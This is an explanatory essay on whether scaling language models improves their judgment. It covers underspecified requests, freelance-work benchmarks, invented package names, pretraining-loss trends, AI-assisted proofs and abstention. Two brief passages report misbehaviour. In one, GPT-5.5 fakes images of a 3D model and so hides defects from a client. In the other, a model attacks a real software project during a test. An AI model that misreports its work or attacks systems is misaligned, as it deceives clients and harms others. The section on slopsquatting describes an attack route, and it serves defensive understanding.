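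Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by about 10 points on version 1.1 and by 28 points on version 2.0. Better judgment about unstated requirements could explain the wider gap, but so could greater skill with large changes, since the reference solutions in version 2.0 modify 67% more files on average. The standard is also stricter than that of many real projects. Cognition's reviewers often found cases that the projects' already merged code had overlooked, so some accepted human work might score zero.

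### When the request leaves something out

A software request can leave out information that is in the existing code and information that only the user knows. Asking about the first kind wastes the user's time. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete old customer accounts. The code may show how the company records a customer's last visit, but not whether "old" means one year or five. The agent should ask which the company means, since deletion may be permanent.

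The engineers who audited SWE-bench Pro had to make the same distinction. OpenAI counted a task as underspecified only if its tests enforced something a developer couldn't reasonably infer, and noted that nearby code often resolves an ambiguity.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, tested whether agents ask for missing information when they should. They removed details from SWE-bench Verified problems and let agents question a simulated user who had the full description. The agents rarely asked unless the prompt encouraged them to, and they had trouble telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones. When they did ask, they solved considerably more problems. As with ambiguous search queries, a model that doesn't ask may still have noticed that something was missing. The study used models from 2024, so current agents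 may behave differently.

Most benchmarks for paid work can't measure this ability. In SWE-bench, the agent has nobody to ask, so one that stopped to request a missing detail would fail, while one that guessed it correctly would pass.

Some limits are too obvious for clients to write down. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had attacked a real software project during a test, even though the model often called such attacks harmful when asked about them separately.

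### Would a client pay for it?

Much paid work outside software has no automatic tests. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects for *Remote Labor Index* in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Most came from freelancers, who supplied the client's instructions and files along with their own finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

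Human reviewers compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the agent's work was at least as good as the freelancer's.

| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate |
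|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, the best agent tested | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figures come from 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on an update by the Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI. The November figure comes from Anthropic, which also reports about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

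Mazeika and colleagues report that reviewers agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence that the reviewers were reliable than it seems, because almost all of the work was unacceptable. Two reviewers who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. At an automation rate of 41.3%, reviewers deciding at random would agree only about 52% of the time, so 94% agreement would now be much stronger evidence of reliability.

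### Lack of skill, or failure to notice?

Some of the failures in the 2025 tests required no professional skill to detect. Mazeika and colleagues found corrupt or empty files, missing parts and videos that ended too soon. An agent could have caught many of these by opening the file and comparing it with the client's instructions. Other work was complete but amateurish. An agent may produce an ugly logo because it can't recognize that the logo is ugly, or because it can't draw a better one.

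One way to separate the two is to add a checker and measure how much the work improves. According to 新智元, the July agents had a checker, a second agent that played a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the instructions, then sent the work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety believes that the checker made extra spending much more effective.

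The results can't show how much the checker helped, because the models had also changed. Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, partly because it cost more to run. A fair test would run the same model on the same budget with and without the checker. Even with the improved set-up, GPT-5.5 completed only 6.3% of the projects to the required standard, so either it lacked the skill or its checker missed many problems.

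Some evidence suggests that AI checkers miss a lot. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human reviewers with AI graders that it had adjusted to match human decisions about older models. The graders ranked the newer models in roughly the right order but overrated GPT-5.5's work by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8's by about 2.5. To judge a 3D model, a grader has to open it in the right software and examine it from several angles, which is still difficult for agents.

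In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and only opening the model itself revealed the deception. This failure differs from overlooking a corrupt file. If the agent faked the images because it had detected defects in the 3D model, it had assessed its work correctly and then hidden the defects from the client.

### Partly finished work

Partial credit can make an agent look more useful than it is. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested models on tasks its staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two in its title, and found that none met the standard Epoch sets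 for its employees.

The value of partly finished work depends on how easily someone can find and fix the rest. A colleague can fix a chart with the right data but the wrong colours in a minute, but if one of its ten figures is wrong and nothing marks which one, they may have to check all ten. An agent that points out what it is unsure of can therefore be more useful than one that gets slightly more right but doesn't say where the problems might be.

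### Packages that don't exist

Programmers usually install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and upload malware under it, so that anyone who follows the model's advice installs the malware. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting".

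Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated a 2024 study with newer models. Five models answered nearly 40,000 programming questions each, and Churilov checked the packages they named against two package registries. Depending on the model, between 3.63% and 5.02% of package mentions referred to packages that did not exist. The lowest of these rates was slightly higher than the 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the 2024 study. Commercial models in that study averaged 5.2%.

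Open models improved, from an average rate of 21.7% in the 2024 study to 4.80% for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new study.

The ranking depends on the measure. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest share of answers containing one, 2.15%, largely because it refused or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. Among the questions it did answer, the share was about 3.1%, third among the five models.

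These results may not apply to the strongest current models. The study tested five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning effort to save money, and neither Claude model used extended reasoning. The questions had been public since the original study, so newer models may have trained on them.

A coding agent can often discover that it made up a package name when the installation fails. But if an attacker has registered that name, the installation succeeds, and the agent would have to check who published the package, when, and whether other projects use it.

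So far, few attackers seem to have taken advantage of this. Only about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months. An early version of Churilov's work accidentally made some of the names public, but those were no more likely to be registered than the rest. But at least 23 packages that the models recommended had previously contained malicious software, which the registries had removed. All five models also invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

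### The person who accepts the answer

In many workplaces, the person using a model is the last check on its output. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, Marcoccia and colleagues (2026) found that people were far less willing to say "I don't know" when AI advice was available.

Answering more often could be sensible if the model's advice is usually right, but it becomes a problem when the model is guessing. A programmer who didn't know which package to use might once have said so and asked a colleague. If a model suggests a plausible name, the same programmer may install it without asking anyone.

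## Does scaling close the gap?

The share of freelance projects that the best agent completed to a client's standard rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. But the lowest rate at which any tested model invented package names barely changed between a 2024 study and its 2026 repeat. People use "scaling" to describe several of the many changes developers made over these periods.

### Four kinds of scaling

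| Kind | What increases | What it could improve | Why judgment might not improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | Parameters, text and computation for next-token prediction | Knowledge, and familiarity with rare facts and methods | The loss gives no credit for abstaining |
| More reward training | Problems solved for a reward after pretraining | Long solutions, and any habit the reward favours | The reward may favour guessing |
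| More reasoning effort | Intermediate text for each answer | Calculation and keeping track of steps | Extra text can't supply a missing fact |
| More attempts with a checker | Answers the model writes before someone or something picks one | The chance that a right answer is among them | The checker may make the same mistakes as the model |

Better pretraining, the initial training on next-token prediction, can add knowledge without changing when a model abstains. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100 and guesses wrongly at the rest, because its reward gave no credit for "I don't know". With more pretraining and the same reward, it knows 60 and gives 40 wrong answers instead of 60. This helps its users, but the model still guesses at every question it can't answer, so its hallucination rate, measured over those questions, is 100% both times. Extra knowledge helps even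 less when the user has left out a necessary detail, such as their dog's weight, because no training text contains it.

Better pretraining could still help indirectly. To abstain at the right times, a model needs to estimate its chance of being right, and a better predictor may estimate this more accurately. Post-training then affects whether the model uses that estimate. Pretraining loss doesn't measure this effect because, as Kaplan points out, the loss does not depend on reward training.

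### Who believes what

Pachocki comes closest to the view that scaling is enough. He considers progress in training better predictors the key to understanding advances in AI. But he also proposes that developers agree on limits, defined partly by loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This suggests he doesn't expect good behaviour to follow from a lower loss.

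Other supporters of scaling have changed their minds about pretraining, some more than once. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and early champion of larger models, told Reuters in November 2024 that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Raschka says he argued throughout 2025 that pretraining had not plateaued and had only become boring compared with reward training.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that larger neural networks would not reason reliably without explicit symbolic machinery. He has since given the models credit for some results. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes an article in which he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis said that successful mathematicians might list an Olympiad gold medal on their CVs all their lives. He can respect the result and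 still hold his older objection, which is about how far such success carries over to other tasks.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has changed her view less. In 2024 she and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models puzzles about letter sequences, then repeated them with the alphabet in a scrambled order. People did about as well as before, and the models did worse. In an August 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she calls AI an "alien intelligence" and argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. She recommends methods that psychologists use on babies and animals. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic. Hans was reading his questioner's posture, so he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

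A third group holds that rewards and tests matter more than size. The clearest example is Kalai and colleagues, who blame common tests for rewarding guesses. Kalai's emphasis has shifted. His 2024 paper with Santosh Vempala dealt with the errors that pretraining makes unavoidable, and the later work also explains why those errors survive post-training. Kaplan now partly belongs to this group. He was the first author of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which showed that loss falls predictably as models, data and computation grow. In a December 2026 article, he argues that loss misses much of what makes a model capable.

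Some OpenAI researchers work on the same problem. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview with a post-training researcher, covers moving from verifiable rewards to "messy user utility" and spending more computation on each answer to make it more likely to be correct.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI measured how well 13 models since GPT-3.5 predicted a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR puts the ratio anywhere between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och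 kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

This is good evidence that pretraining still has room to improve, but weaker evidence about why. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then benefited from two years of research all at once. If so, the fast rate is partly a one-off. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and its earlier decline was steadier.

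The chart may mislead. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that recent models may predict code better because developers trained them on more of it.

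More computation doesn't explain all of the progress either. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set records, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Kaplan credits better training methods.

### How much capability comes from elsewhere

Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) give the figures. The third column converts each loss into the typical probability (a geometric average) that the model gave to the next token.

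| Model | Pretraining loss | Typical probability of the next token | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |

The small differences in loss compound, so over 100 tokens GPT-4.5 gives the real text about 16 times the probability that GPT-4o does. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, while the reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher with almost no change in loss. Loss was also nearly the same across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

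So reward training can add a great deal that pretraining loss doesn't capture. These comparisons don't isolate its effect, though, because o1 and o3 also write far more intermediate text than GPT-4o does. That extra text might explain why, in METR's analysis, progress on two capability indexes did not speed up in 2026 when the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster. Techkoll describes a hypothesis from METR researchers that models also differ in how well they use additional output. If OpenAI's earlier gains came mostly from better use of intermediate text and its later ones mostly from pretraining, both indexes could rise steadily throughout.

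Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of the improvement in open-weight models came from something other than lower pretraining loss. It uses 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each model's index score from its pretraining loss and release date. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equal loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight scores. The ratio is 52%, with a plausible range from 35% to 75%, so roughly half of the improvement came from something other than lower loss. Measuring loss on web text or other writing instead of code made little difference, which partly answers Ord's worry. But the release date stands in for everything that changed over time, including training aimed at the benchmarks.

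Longer trends also suggest that reward training mattered. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best index scores rose 90% faster after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) reports that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, and that each company's pace about doubled once. That pattern would make sense if Anthropic adopted large-scale reward training later than OpenAI did.

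These tests all measure capability, so an index built from them can rise for years while models remain just as likely to answer a question that has no answer.

### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics provides the most impressive evidence for scaling. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the result, which implies two other central conjectures of the field. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Mathematicians had proved it in three dimensions only the year before.

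On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes about 17 million lines of Lean code with no readable paper. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

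The next day the Lean community confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis. A week earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask of any such proof: whether the formal statement matches the original, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians ran several different proof-checkers, which makes a bug in any one of them matter less.

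A model could not have recited these proofs, because none existed, whereas with altered school problems it is less clear what the model saw in training. Pattern matching could plausibly have suggested the steps of a short proof, with Lean rejecting the bad ones. But a proof of millions of lines also requires choosing which intermediate results to aim for, and random suggestions would almost never succeed. Together with OpenAI's result, the proof is strong evidence that current systems can reason about problems that nobody has solved.

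The model's share of the credit varies from case to case. Alpöge guided Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The several hundred other results OpenAI released in October needed much less guidance, since most came from a single prompt.

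### When nothing can check the answer exactly

With an exact checker, a model can be useful even if it is rarely right. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Out of 5,000 attempts, at least one will be right about 99% of the time, and Lean will identify it. The fallible checker from the earlier worked example, which accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, would approve about 1,500 of the 5,000 attempts, of which only four or five would be right. The user could not rely on that checker's approval, even though the model is equally good in both cases.

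The proofs therefore reveal little about whether a model can detect its own errors. Judging that would require knowing how many false proofs it produced along the way and how confident it was in them. The local smoothing proof is slightly better evidence than the Riemann proof. The models found it on October 18 and formalized it in Lean the next day, so the argument was apparently already correct when Lean checked it. But it is a single case, selected because it succeeded.

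Models can also find errors in unformalised mathematics. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician's 940-page human-written draft of a proof of the same hypothesis appeared. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in it within hours. A count of false alarms would help here too, since a reader who objected to every claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis would nearly always have been right.

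Everyday work offers far fewer exact checks, and models' results are less impressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured in human working time. Extrapolations from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this gap may come from differences between the tasks and from the extrapolation, which converts one kind of score into another. The gap is also consistent with benchmarks favouring tasks that a program can grade.

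### Unfamiliar puzzles

François Chollet, a software engineer, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure reasoning on unfamiliar tasks. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third version consists of small games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the tests and keeps many of the tasks secret.

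| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2024 | 1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1 | Preview of o3, 6 attempts per task | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | 1 | Preview of o3, 1,024 attempts per task | 87.5% |
| 2025 | 2 | Released version of o3 | about 3% |
| February 2026 | 2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| March 2026 | 3 | Leading models at launch | under 1% |

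Four years of larger models added five points on the first version of ARC. Reward training and reasoning effort then added about 70, although OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on some of the public ARC tasks. More attempts also helped. In June 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each task and kept those that reproduced the example grids, an exact check much like the one Lean provides for a proof. GPT-4o got about half of a public set right this way, compared with 5% on the hidden tasks when it answered directly.

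Scores have fallen with each new version of the test, but models recovered on the second version within a year. This gives both critics and supporters of scaling some evidence. The falls suggest that part of each high score came from familiarity with the format. Still, the recoveries make it hard to argue that any particular version is out of reach, and the launch scores on the third version predate all the models that lead other tests today. The third version's score also depends partly on how many moves a system needs compared with people, so a system can solve some tasks and still score low.

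ARC-AGI has little to say about judgment in any case. Every task has an answer, and a solver gains nothing by declining.

### Larger models that stopped declining

The best-known evidence that scaling harms judgment comes from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024). Zhou and colleagues tested successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information, and classified each reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

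The larger, more heavily post-trained models were right more often. They also avoided fewer questions, but they gave wrong answers to many of the ones that earlier models had avoided. The models still failed some easy problems in areas where they could solve hard ones, so users could not safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty. People who did check often accepted wrong answers.

Model size and post-training increased together, so the study doesn't show that size caused the change. A reply that wandered off the question could also count as avoidant, so some of the early models' avoidance was incompetence. The trend has not continued in all newer models. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the SimpleQA questions it would have got wrong, and Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4%. The finding describes models up to GPT-4, whose developers mostly rewarded helpful answers.

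### What each kind of scaling has changed

The table lists these results alongside those from earlier sections. "Untested" means that no study described here isolated that kind of scaling well enough to determine its effect.

| Measure | More pretraining or parameters | More reward training | More reasoning effort | More attempts with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems with exact answers | Improves | Improves | Improves | Improves |
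| ARC-AGI, version 1 | Nearly flat up to 2024 | Improves | Improves | Improves |
| Keeping accuracy when a problem changes | Mostly flat | Mostly improves | Untested | Untested |
| Getting easy questions right every time | Untested | Untested | Improves on text, nearly flat on pictures | Untested |
| Judging whether an answer is correct | Untested | Mixed when the reward is for solving, improves when it is for checking | Flat on facts | Untested |
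| Abstaining on unanswerable questions | Flat | Worsens, unless the reward covers abstention | Usually worsens | Untested |
| Declining when the model doesn't know | No clear trend | Depends on the reward | Untested | Improves |
| Deciding whether to ask the user again | Improves in two families | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Completing paid projects | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

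Most of the improvements are in the top two rows, where answers can be checked exactly. In the last row, agents' scores rose sharply, but developers changed the models, budgets and checking procedure together. The improvement in declining to answer came from a simple safeguard, in which a model answered twice and abstained when its answers disagreed.

Several cells in the table rest on little evidence, especially those on abstention after reward training and on training a model to check answers. Those results come from a few models, some of them small. Many of the "flat" results date from 2024 and 2025, before OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly, so they don't rule out a benefit from this year's pretraining.

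The comparisons in the first column also don't isolate the effect of size. Developers post-train an 8-billion-parameter model and a 405-billion one separately, and even identical post-training would affect them differently. Suppose both are trained on an example that answers "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital. A model that knows the fact learns to state what it knows, while one that doesn't learns to give a confident answer anyway. Training on "I don't know" instead would teach a model that knows the answer to withhold it.

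### How the positions hold up

The claim that scaling is enough is strongest for problems with exact answers, where all four kinds of scaling help. It is also reasonable for questions where models lack knowledge, because a model that knows more has fewer occasions to abstain. Claude Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the models of 2025, despite a high hallucination rate. That argument doesn't extend to ambiguous and underspecified questions, where the missing information is in the user's head. The only evidence in the table that larger models are better at deciding when to ask comes from two pairs of models, and differences in post-training could explain it.

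The critics' stronger claim, that language models can't reason about new problems, is no longer tenable after this autumn's proofs. Marcus could fairly answer that Lean is explicit symbolic machinery of the kind he has long recommended, but Lean only checked the arguments, and Claude and OpenAI's models still had to help find them. Mitchell's more modest claim, that success on one kind of task is weak evidence about another, fits the difference between the top of the table and the rest. But critics can repeat that claim after every success unless they name in advance a result that would change their minds, which is why Mitchell's proposals for better tests are useful.

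The view that rewards and tests determine whether the gap closes explains the most results. It predicts that training for correct final answers will discourage abstention and that rewarding abstention will reverse this, as happened with Abstain-R1. But rewards have not produced a general habit of weighing confidence against the stakes. In Moon's experiments, asking a trained model to keep its reply to a few words undid its caution. Size may matter here, since Moon's two largest models partly followed a threshold that had little effect on the smaller ones.

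Rewards also require someone to define the right behaviour and a way to recognise it automatically. A program can recognise it for an arithmetic problem with a deleted number, but this is much harder for a request that only a careful colleague would query.

A direct test would take copies of one model from several stages of pretraining and train each copy separately with two versions of the same reward, one that gives credit for appropriate abstention and one that doesn't. If sensible abstention depends mainly on lower loss, later copies should abstain more sensibly under both rewards. If it depends mainly on the reward, the difference between the two versions should be about the same at every stage. If a model needs a certain level of ability before it can benefit from the reward, the difference should grow as pretraining continues. The Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate versions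 of its OLMo models, so researchers outside the large companies could run this experiment on a modest scale.
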